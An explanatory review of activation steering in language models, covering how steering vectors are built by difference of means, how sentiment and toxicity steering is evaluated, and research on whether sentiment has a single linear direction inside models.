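# Activation steering for sentiment and toxicity in language models

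## What activation steering is and how a steering vector is made

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing what a language model writes by altering its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). A researcher picks a trait, such as positive sentiment, finds a direction in the model's activations associated with it, and shifts the activations along that direction as the model generates text. Sentiment and toxicity (rude, hateful or otherwise abusive language) were among the first targets. Researchers often treat them as coarse traits, meaning properties of a text as a whole, and expect them to be easier to isolate than context-dependent behaviours such as emotional support, where the right response depends on who is speaking and what came before.

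### From tokens to activations

Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer first looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the activation at "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" a few tokens back. The feed-forward part transforms each token's list separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

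intermediate activation = previous activation + attention output

new activation = intermediate activation + feed-forward output

Both parts add to the list instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's residual stream by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

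Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, just as each layer adds its own output, and every later layer then computes on the sum. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream persists unless a later layer removes it. Attention also copies information from one token's residual stream to another's, so a change at one position can affect the tokens that follow.

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent many concepts as directions in the residual stream, each spread over many coordinates. A single coordinate need not mean anything, because the whole space could be rotated, along with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior.

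### The recipe and a worked example

The commonest way to find such a direction is a difference of means. Take a set of texts that have the trait and a set that lack it, run the model on both, and record the activations at one chosen layer. Then subtract one average from the other:

steering vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

During generation, multiply the steering vector by a number, the steering strength, and add the result to the activation at the same layer:

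steered activation = activation + strength × steering vector

Suppose a model had only three dimensions, and a loving prompt produced the activation (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and a hateful prompt produced (−1.0, 0.7, 0.8). Subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector, (3.0, −0.2, 0.2). If the model's activation while writing another text is (−0.5, 1.0, 0.0), steering with a strength of 0.5 adds (1.5, −0.1, 0.1) and gives (1.0, 0.9, 0.1). This moves the first coordinate from the hateful side towards the loving side and hardly changes the other two. A strength of −0.5 would move the activation the other way, to (−2.0, 1.1, −0.1). A strength of 5 would give (14.5, 0.0, 1.0), which is far beyond either original prompt and erases whatever the second coordinate recorded about the text. At high strengths, real models have the same problem and usually produce repetitive or incoherent text.

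The example also shows a weakness of using one pair of prompts. The small differences in the second and third coordinates may come from word length or how common each word is, rather than from love or hate. If a second pair gave a difference of (2.6, 0.3, −0.2), averaging the two differences would give (2.8, 0.05, 0.0) and cancel most of the unrelated part.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, accept this noise for simplicity. They use a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens. They then subtract one prompt's activations from the other's and add the scaled difference to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average the differences over hundreds of pairs instead. Each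 pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the letter that shows its opposite. They record the activations at the answer letter. Because the two texts differ only in that token, the subtraction removes much of what the question itself contributes.

### Choices that the recipe leaves open

Four things remain to be settled: the layer, the token positions, the strength and the contrast texts.

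Steering usually works best at a layer in the middle of the network. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller model and layer 14 or 15 in the larger. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, towards the topic of weddings, steering at the first layer already had an effect, which grew at later layers up to layer 6 and then declined.

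Methods differ more in which token positions they change. Turner and colleagues alter only the opening positions of the prompt, and attention carries the effect to later positions. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the prompt, so it acts directly on each new token.

Strength is the hardest setting to choose. According to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), researchers most often try a fixed set of values and keep the one whose outputs human or model judges score highest. If they then report results on the same prompts, those results will look somewhat better than they should. Strengths also can't be compared directly between studies, because the length of the steering vector depends on the model, the layer and the texts used to make it. A strength of 3 may change the activations much more in one paper than in another. One remedy,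 which *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) includes among its methods, is to rescale the vector to a standard length first. Even then, a strength that suits one input may be wrong for the next. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which steering was fragile and a single strength for all inputs often gave poor results. This is the main argument for conditional steering, which applies or scales the change according to the current input's activations, whereas the basic method applies the same change to every input.

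What the vector represents depends on the contrast texts. If all the positive texts are restaurant reviews and all the negative ones are political comments, the difference of means will contain topic as well as sentiment. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a useful control, a vector built from the same texts shuffled into two random groups. If the shuffled vector changes the output as much as the real one, the real vector's effect doesn't depend on the labels.

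Instead of averaging activations, researchers can train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights as the steering vector. They can also use gradient descent to adjust a vector step by step until the model produces the desired text.

### How steering differs from other ways of controlling text

Prompting changes the model's input, for example by adding the instruction "reply warmly", which the model processes like any other text. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which prompting does not, so someone who can only send text to a company's server can't use it. But a steering vector takes up no room in the prompt, and its strength can be adjusted continuously, while an instruction can only be reworded. Even so, when Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma models from Google, no steering method had a stronger effect than a good prompt without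 also causing more side effects.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples. It can teach a model things that steering probably cannot, but it takes more computation. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune the smaller Llama 2 model on 1,000 examples, and less than five minutes on one to compute a steering vector. The vector is also easy to remove, which restores the original model exactly.

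Classifier-guided decoding changes the probabilities of the next token without changing the model's weights or activations. Suppose the model gives "awful" a probability of 0.6 and "lovely" 0.4, and a sentiment classifier gives the text a 0.1 probability of being positive with "awful" and 0.9 with "lovely". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word and rescaling gives about 0.14 for "awful" and 0.86 for "lovely". *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) describes GeDi, a system guided by small language models trained on particular classes of text. Decoding methods of this kind have to run the extra model alongside the main one throughout generation, while a fixed steering vector requires one addition per token.

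### Work before 2023

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without using sentiment labels. A recurrent network is an older design than the transformer and carries one internal state forward through the text. One of the 4,096 units in that state tracked sentiment so closely that a threshold on it alone classified IMDb film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

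The researchers then held that unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, which produced mostly positive reviews at +1 and mostly negative ones at −1. They printed samples but reported no success rate, and some of the "negative" reviews contained positive sentences. They left open why the unit existed, but suggested that knowing a review's sentiment helps a great deal in predicting its next words. Nearly every review expresses a sentiment, so if this explanation is right, a model trained on more varied text might be less likely to develop a separate unit for it.

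*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to transformers. Its method, PPLM, attaches a small classifier to GPT-2. Before each new token, PPLM computes how the activations would have to change to raise the classifier's score for the desired trait, and moves them a little in that direction, usually three to ten times. These activations are the stored keys and values that attention uses to draw on earlier tokens. The update also includes a term that keeps the output close to that of the unmodified model, because without it the text soon degenerates into strings that score well on the classifier but read badly.

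Human raters found the intended sentiment in 19.3% of texts from the unmodified GPT-2 and in 39.6% after the change to the activations. Fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Generating several ordinary texts and letting the classifier pick the best did about as well, at 41.5%, with no loss of fluency. Combining the two methods raised the figure to 73.7%, so much of the improvement came from selection. The samples were also small, with 45 texts for each sentiment.

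PPLM cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6% on openings that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist text. The results were less clear on three plain openings, each the name of an ethnic or religious group. The share fell from 10% to 6% on one and from 12% to 4% on another, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third. The method was slow because it repeated its calculation for every token.

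In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used a method close to the current one. They first tested whether adding a single vector could make a small GPT-2 model produce a given sentence exactly. Using gradient descent, they found such a vector for nearly every sentence they tried when they added it at the middle layers, but the model reproduced sentences poorly when they added it at the embedding or just before the output.

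To steer sentiment, the researchers took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews and ran a separate search to find a vector for each sentence. They averaged the vectors in each group and took the difference between the two means. They then added a multiple of this difference to a new sentence's own vector to change its sentiment. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 but became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. "The taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" only at 2.0. The method matched some systems designed for the task, but the best translation-based systems did much better. The 2023 methods also used subtraction, but they recorded activations directly from the model instead of searching for vectors. The best-known early example is the love-minus-hate vector.

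### Why sentiment and toxicity came first, and how researchers score the results

Early successes in activation steering cluster around sentiment and toxicity because these traits were convenient to study. Contrasting texts are easy to write or collect, since a one-star and a five-star review of the same restaurant form a natural pair. Labelled data was also available. Dathathri and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, and their toxicity classifier on comments from a public Jigsaw competition. Automatic classifiers could then score thousands of outputs without human readers. This convenience is not evidence that models represent sentiment or toxicity more simply than other traits. A trait with no classifier may be just as easy to steer, though it may be much harder to show that the steering worked.

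A typical evaluation has three parts, the first of which is a trait score. Toxicity scores have usually come from Perspective API, a commercial classifier that defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its scores range from 0 to 1, and researchers read them as probabilities. Sentiment scores come from a classifier trained on reviews or tweets. This should not be the classifier used for steering, so Dathathri and colleagues checked their results with a second one, trained on different reviews. Audits of these classifiers examine how far their scores can be trusted.

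The second part is fluency, usually measured by perplexity. A language model, preferably not the one being steered, assigns a probability to each token in the output given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, so if every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values mean more predictable text.

The third is relevance to the prompt, which matters because a model that answered every question with "what a lovely day" would score high on both sentiment and fluency. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), another version of the *Activation Addition* paper, uses a separate model to turn the prompt and its continuation into vectors and measures the angle between them. More recent work often uses a language model to judge relevance. Yang and colleagues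 have one rate each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three measures (the trait, relevance and fluency) and take the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 therefore scores 0, while an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

Toxicity also has a standard set of prompts, *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it from about 100,000 English sentences collected from web pages linked on Reddit. They drew 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, because a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt for a model to continue. About 22,000 of these prompts are themselves toxic, with a Perspective score of at least 0.5.

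In this test, a model generates 25 short continuations of each opening, and its toxicity is summarized by two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the most toxic continuation of each opening, averaged over openings. Toxicity probability is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. On toxic openings, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 and a toxicity probability of 0.88. On harmless openings, the values were still 0.51 and 0.48.

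Both numbers are based on the worst of many continuations, so they depend heavily on how many are drawn. If each continuation had a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation would be 72% with 25 draws but only 40% with 10. In an early comparison by Gehman and colleagues, PPLM had the lowest toxicity of the methods tested, at 0.32 and 0.17 on harmless openings. But it took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they drew only 10 continuations per opening from PPLM and 25 from the others. Part of PPLM's lead may come from this smaller sample.

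## Why one fixed vector might suit some traits and not others

In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) expect coarse traits to be easier to steer. They write that traits such as sentiment and toxicity have a relatively linear and context-independent structure, while socially grounded behaviours depend heavily on the interaction. However, their experiments on empathy and negotiation led them to argue that socially grounded behaviours also correspond to approximately linear directions. Their initial contrast combines separate claims about linearity and context, and the claim about context is ambiguous.

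### Three meanings of "context-independent"

Calling a trait context-independent could mean that it has the same direction in activation space on every input, that a reader can judge a text for it without seeing what came before, or that the same change is desirable on every input. Chebrolu and colleagues do not separate these meanings. Separating them is only an aid to analysis, but it is useful because a trait can be context-independent in one sense and not in another, and each sense needs a different kind of study.

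To test whether a trait has one direction inside the model, researchers can compute a steering vector from film reviews and another from conversations and measure the angle between them, or train a classifier on the activations from one kind of text and test it on the other. Tests on isolated sentences may not be enough, though. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information on the "factual" side of a direction at the start of a conversation can be on the "non-factual" side by the end. The changes mostly affected information relevant to the conversation and left generic information alone. Steering along such a direction could have very different effects at different points in the conversation. Readers can usually judge a factual statement without knowing what the speakers said earlier, so a trait that is easy to judge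 in isolation may still lack a stable direction.

Raters can test whether a text can be judged without context by scoring the same replies with and without the preceding conversation, which requires no access to a model. "The food was awful" is negative almost anywhere, but "well, that was quick" could be praise for a courier or a complaint about a battery. "Go back where you came from" is sensible advice to a lost hiker but abuse when shouted at an immigrant. "I'm so sorry" is supportive after a death and baffling after a promotion. Emotional support probably depends on context more often than sentiment does, but the difference is one of degree.

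The third meaning concerns what users want. To test it, researchers have to generate text from varied inputs, rate whether each reply was appropriate, and compare unconditional with conditional steering. Sentiment can fail this test as clearly as support does, since a push towards cheerfulness may improve a product description but ruin a condolence letter. Toxicity reduction is closer to being desirable everywhere, but a novelist may want a hateful character to sound hateful, and a moderator may need an accurate summary of an abusive message. Chebrolu and colleagues likewise conclude that a fixed vector supplies a behavioural direction but does not indicate when the behaviour is appropriate.

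### What "linear" means

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) is the source researchers cite most often for a theory of linearity. It identifies three ideas that people call "linear", and its main theoretical result connects them. The first is that differences such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" all point the same way. The second is that a linear classifier can read a concept from the model's activations. The third, which steering needs, is that adding a vector changes one concept without changing others.

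Their starting point is the model's last step, where the final token's activation serves as a context vector and every possible next word has a word vector. The probability of a word is proportional to *e* raised to the dot product of the two vectors, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. For two candidate words, this gives:

log(probability of "queen" / probability of "king") = context vector · ("queen" vector − "king" vector)

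If all male–female word pairs differ along one direction, the right-hand side is a reading of the context along that direction, so a linear classifier can recover the concept. Adding a steering vector to the context vector gives:

new log ratio = old log ratio + strength × steering vector · ("queen" vector − "king" vector)

Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0), "queen" minus "king" is (2, 0), and the French "roi" minus "king" is (0, 3). Steering at a strength of 0.5 adds 1 to the log odds of "queen" over "king", which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The odds of "roi" over "king" do not change, because the dot product of (1, 0) and (0, 3) is zero. Park and colleagues define an ideal steering vector as one that has a positive dot product with the target concept's word direction and a zero dot product with the word direction of every concept that can vary independently of the target.

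Finding such a vector is harder than the example suggests, because training does not fix the angles between word vectors. Stretching all the word vectors along one axis and shrinking the context vectors to match would leave every probability unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore choose a measure of angle under which independent concepts are perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product and estimate it from how word vectors vary across the vocabulary. It also converts a direction found from word pairs into a steering vector.

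They tested the theory on a Llama 2 model with 27 concepts, including verb tense, plurals, country and capital, and English and French. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and they averaged the differences between the paired words to get its direction. They then compared each pair's difference with the average of the others. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs agreed far more than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". In a steering test, they added the male-to-female vector after the words "Long live the". "Queen" became the most probable next word, and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most probable word at the highest steering strength was "woman", with "queen" second.

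Park and colleagues do not explicitly place complex social behaviours outside the scope of linear decomposition, although Chebrolu and colleagues cite their paper as doing so. Their theory covers only concepts that have two values and whose value can be read from the output word alone, and it does not address intermediate layers. These conditions exclude empathy, since one word rarely settles whether a reply is supportive, but they also exclude the tone of a whole review or comment for the same reason. Neither sentiment nor toxicity is among the paper's 27 concepts. The paper therefore does not directly support either side of the contrast between coarse traits and social behaviour.

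A follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. Positive sentiment has an obvious opposite, but toxicity is more like the animal example, because a text without abuse can be friendly, dull or technical. Emotional support resembles toxicity in this respect, since texts without it vary just as widely.

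The evidence from perpendicular directions has also drawn criticism. A LessWrong post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, argues that the pattern appears almost everywhere, even where the theory predicts it should not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) explains that even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The steering tests are better evidence because they check whether the probabilities of other words stay the same. Another problem is that word pairs can differ in more than one respect, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) warns that pairs alone may not isolate the intended concept.

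Lee and colleagues also show that the exact version of the hypothesis matters. The strong version, that models represent every concept as a direction, is false for at least some models. For example, researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version, that models represent some concepts this way, is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always exclude a concept that fails. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that there is a family of hypotheses rather than one. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers specify the model, layer, concept and test texts for every claim, and whether a classifier can merely read the concept or the model also uses it to produce its output.

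Whether researchers find a single direction for a concept can depend on how they describe it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Something similar could be true of emotional support. A direction for "sympathetic words" might vary from one conversation to the next, while a direction for "responds to the other person's feelings" stayed the same. Failing to find a single direction for support under one description would therefore not rule out finding one under another.

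### From the last layer to the middle

Park and colleagues' equations apply at the end of the network, where the context vector is combined with the word vectors. Steering usually works best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues note that studies of sentiment and detoxification, among others, also find the clearest linear structure there, and that nobody has yet explained why. The equations cannot justify adding a vector in the middle layers, because it then passes through several more nonlinear layers.

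Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, address part of this gap. For a small enough change, a layer behaves much like multiplication by a matrix:

layer(activation + change) ≈ layer(activation) + matrix × change

This matrix, the Jacobian, records how much a small change in each input coordinate changes each output coordinate. It generally depends on the activation, so the same steering vector could change the last layer one way while the model writes a review and another way while it writes a condolence. If the matrix were the same for every input, the vector would always have the same effect on the last layer, and the last-layer theory could then be applied.

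Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 of these matrices at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using different prompts, and scored the similarity of every pair from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, the score varied less across layers and was around 0.5 in the middle. They report consistent results for other models.

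These results make it more plausible that a fixed vector can have a consistent effect, but the similarity is weakest in the region where steering tends to work best. The score also compares only the main directions in which a layer's output moves, not which changes to the input produce the movement, so two matrices could get a perfect score and still turn the same steering vector into different outputs. The approximation also gets worse as the change gets larger. In the error bound that Skifstad and colleagues use, doubling the change quadruples the possible error at that layer, which may be one reason high steering strengths produce incoherent text.

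Local linearity also concerns how a change travels through the network, which doesn't establish that a trait has a single direction. A perfectly linear layer would pass on a useless steering vector just as well as a good one. Skifstad and colleagues still obtain their directions from a difference of means at each layer. Their method measures how far the current activation falls short of a target along the direction and scales the addition to match. They found it useful to vary the strength by input in this way, even though the layers behave similarly across inputs.

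### When averaging works

Whether a difference of means finds a useful direction depends on how much the individual contrasts have in common. Each contrast, meaning the activation on a text with the trait minus the activation on its counterpart, can be written as a sum:

contrast = shared part + part specific to the context

Averaging keeps the shared part and replaces the context-specific parts with their average. If those parts point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel.

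In an invented example, the sentiment contrast is (1, 0.1) for a restaurant review and (1, −0.1) for a film review. The first coordinate represents positive tone, and the second represents differences in how people praise food and films. The mean of the two contrasts is (1, 0). Its squared length is 1, and each original contrast has a squared length of 1.01, so using the mean in both settings keeps 99% of the squared length.

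For emotional support, the two contrasts might be (1, 1) for a reply to grief and (1, −1) for a reply to good news. The first coordinate is warmth, and the second runs from celebration at −1 to consolation at +1. The mean is again (1, 0), but each contrast now has a squared length of 2, so the mean captures only half of it. The mean keeps general warmth but loses the difference between comforting someone and congratulating them.

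Collecting more examples would not recover the second component. A thousand pairs divided equally between grief and good news would only give a more precise estimate of the same (1, 0). An unequal mixture can be worse. If three quarters of the pairs concerned grief, the mean would be (1, 0.5), and steering with it would add consolation to a reply that should celebrate good news. Increasing the steering strength does not help either, since doubling (1, 0) gives (2, 0), which doubles the warmth without making the reply fit the occasion any better.

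Averaging cancelled noise in the love-and-hate example, but here it cancels something needed in the reply, and it cannot separate the two. A researcher who suspects this problem can compute separate vectors from the grief pairs and the good-news pairs, then choose between them according to the input, which is a form of conditional steering.

But a mean that captures half the squared length need not produce half the effect. The model has already read the user's message, and its activations may record that someone has died. Adding general warmth could be enough if later layers combine it with that information to produce condolences. Then one fixed vector would work for support, even though the ideal change to the activations differs between contexts. Steering can fail in the way the averaging argument describes, but only experiments on generated replies can show how often it does.

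Researchers can measure the quantity from the invented example in a real model by dividing the squared length of the mean contrast by the average squared length of the individual contrasts. A low value may mean that the trait depends on context, but accidental differences between the two texts in each pair also lower it. Averaging the contrasts within each context and then comparing those averages would separate the two causes. Researchers can then compare many behaviours to test whether agreement between contrasts predicts how well steering works.

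### Why the shared part might be larger for sentiment and toxicity

The persistence of tone can explain why a model stores information about it, but not why the model would store it as a single direction. If a comment opens with hostility, the next fifty words are likely to be hostile as well, so a model that tracks hostility will predict them better. Radford and colleagues suggested something similar for the sentiment unit in their review model. A speaker's circumstances also persist, and tracking them should help prediction too. For example, someone who mentions a bereavement is still bereaved ten messages later.

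Training data may matter more. The web contains many documents that are positive or hostile from start to finish, so the signs of each tone often appear together in training. Lee and colleagues describe related evidence from Merullo and colleagues, who studied factual relations in two language models. Relations tended to have a linear form if their terms often occurred together in the training data, as countries and their capitals do, but not if the terms rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found this difference between the two examples in models that had learned both relations well. By analogy, a model could give support well without having a single direction for it. However, this evidence is correlational and concerns facts rather than tone. Expressions of sympathy are also common online, so frequency alone may not separate support from sentiment.

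The simplest explanation is that sentiment and toxicity depend heavily on vocabulary, including words such as "lovely" and "disgusting" and especially insults. A steering vector could make these words more or less likely without changing anything more general, and Park and colleagues' evidence for linearity is also strongest for single words. But vocabulary doesn't separate the traits cleanly. Emotional support has stock phrases too, such as "that sounds hard" and "I'm here for you", while "not bad at all" is praise and contempt can be polite. If vocabulary does explain why steering succeeds, part of that success may also come from classifiers that respond to the same words. One way to check is to build the contrasts from texts without emotionally loaded words and see whether the resulting direction is the same.

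## Studies of how models represent sentiment

Researchers can analyse activations to study whether sentiment has one direction inside a model and whether context changes it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this in detail for GPT-2 and for Pythia, a family of open models, using versions with up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models are small and old by today's standards, but later studies still use many of the same methods.

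### Five ways to find a direction

The researchers built short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and varied the adjectives and verbs. They recorded the activations at the adjectives and looked for a direction separating the positive ones from the negative ones in five ways. Besides the difference of means and the weights of a linear classifier (logistic regression), they tried three other methods:

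- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's.
- Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, again without labels.
- Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the direction along which swapping activations between a positive and a negative review changes the model's answer most.

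The five methods found similar directions, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine of about 0.02 at most with any of them. Difference of means and logistic regression gave nearly the same result. However, all five methods used the same few dozen adjectives, so their agreement shows only that the choice of method makes little difference on this data. Other data could still produce a different direction.

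To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues turned to activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another run. They replaced only the part that lies along the sentiment direction:

patched activation = original activation − its part along the direction + the other text's part along the direction

The researchers tested directions computed from the template reviews on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that a Pythia model had classified correctly. Patching along the direction from distributed alignment search reversed the model's answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the difference of means and 0.6% for a random direction. Both computed directions were much less effective on these real reviews than on the template reviews, where distributed alignment search had reversed the answer 100% of the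 time and the difference of means 81.8%.

Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it is trained to produce this kind of change in the output. Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit to a dataset or produce activations the model would not normally have. But the search never used the Treebank, so overfitting to the template reviews can't explain its success there. Using two dimensions instead of one lowered the share of reversed answers to 49.0%, and using three lowered it to 39.4%. The results for every method come from its best layer, which inflates them somewhat.

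The 17.4% figure is more relevant to steering because most steering vectors come from a difference of means. Steering may have a larger effect than this, though, because patching moves an activation only as far as its value in another real text, while a high steering strength can move it much further.

The researchers also used directional ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along one direction. They chose Treebank reviews that the largest Pythia model had classified correctly and removed the direction found by distributed alignment search at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percent. The model evidently relied heavily, though not entirely, on the direction from distributed alignment search to classify the reviews.

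### Negation and punctuation

A word's position along a fixed sentiment direction can change with context. In "You never fail", the word "fail" is on the negative side of the direction in GPT-2's early layers and on the positive side several layers later. Tigges and colleagues compared the negated word's value along the direction in the first and tenth layers for 27 examples of negation. The value changed sign in 89% of the examples when they measured it along the difference of means, and in 78% to 100% with the other methods. They also found a neuron that activates at "hesitate" when the word follows a negation, as in "I would not hesitate".

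This is a small test on short phrases, but it counts against the idea that the direction reflects only vocabulary. A model that only counted positive and negative words would leave "fail" negative. The result also fits the finding that directions from the template reviews worked best on the Treebank near the middle of the network. In a separate test with adverbs, a k-means direction from the smallest GPT-2 model was no better than chance at the embedding layer but 84% accurate at layer 6. Early activations may mostly reflect individual words, which would make them a worse source for a general sentiment vector.

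Models also gather sentiment from the surrounding text at words and punctuation marks that express none themselves. Tigges and colleagues gave the largest Pythia model stories in which John hates parties and Mary loves them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the last sentence begins "John feels very". The model had to predict whether the next word was "excited" or "nervous". Much of the information it used came from the comma after "John hates parties". Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part, copied this information from the comma to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads used it.

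The researchers measured how much the commas mattered by replacing the information that attention read from them with information from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention patterns fixed so that the model could not compensate by attending to other tokens. Replacing the information at both the phrases and the commas reduced the gap between the scores of the two answers by 75%. Replacing it only at the words before the commas reduced the gap by 38%, and replacing it only at the commas reduced it by 37%. The punctuation mattered more as the amount of irrelevant text after each preference grew. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each preference, replacing the information at the full stops had 1.15 times the effect of replacing it at the phrases, compared with 0.29 times without the extra text.

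The same happened with real reviews. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas cut accuracy on the Treebank by 18 points, nearly half of the 38 points lost when the researchers removed it everywhere. A steering vector added at every position therefore alters the summaries stored at commas as well as the words. The position where researchers record the activations they average also matters, since the last token of a text is often a full stop and may reflect the whole sentence.

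Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether the sentiment direction they found was universal. They thought it might instead be the main component of several directions that the model uses in different tasks, and suspected that it could be split into more specific ones.

### The same events in eight styles

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sentiment direction changes with tone and audience. They used GPT-4o to write descriptions of everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome. In one, a restaurant changes the time of its reservations and either tells its customers clearly or leaves them confused and waiting. GPT-4o wrote both outcomes in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). In the formal version of the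 bad outcome, the restaurant's notice was "inadequately communicated", while the version for children reads "they didn't tell everyone well".

Filtering left 221 of the 300 original events, which gave 221 × 8 × 2 = 3,536 texts. One human annotator checked 80 items and judged the intended style, event and sentiment correct in all of them.

The researchers ran the texts through versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each event and style, they computed the contrast between the positive and negative text. They summed these contrasts over 155 events to find a shared sentiment direction and tested it on 33 other events. They did this once with activations averaged over all tokens and once with the activation at the last token. The table gives medians across layers.

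| Model | Activation | Cosine of tone average with shared direction | Cosine of audience average with shared direction | Share of an individual contrast's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | average of tokens | 0.962 | 0.969 | 19% |
| Mistral | average of tokens | 0.965 | 0.966 | 18% |
| Gemma | average of tokens | 0.968 | 0.963 | 17% |
| Llama | last token | 0.957 | 0.966 | 24% |
| Mistral | last token | 0.953 | 0.960 | 19% |
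| Gemma | last token | 0.975 | 0.975 | 30% |

The average contrast on new events points almost the same way as the shared direction, with cosines between 0.953 and 0.975. But the shared direction accounts for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of an individual contrast, so most of the difference between a good text and its bad counterpart lies in other directions. The share is higher at the last token in all three models, perhaps because the models store the sentence's sentiment at the final full stop, as Pythia did at commas.

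### Why both results can be true

Averaging explains how the two results fit together. The following arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from Du and colleagues. Suppose every contrast has a length of 1, the shared direction accounts for 20% of its squared length, and the remainders are independent of one another. Averaging then keeps the shared part and divides the squared length of the remainder by the number of contrasts:

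cosine = √share / √(share + (1 − share) / number of contrasts)

A single contrast has a cosine of √0.2, or about 0.45, with the shared direction. For an average of 33 contrasts, the cosine is √0.2 / √(0.2 + 0.8/33), or about 0.94, and for an average of 132 it is about 0.985. Two individual contrasts would still typically have a cosine of only 0.2 with each other.

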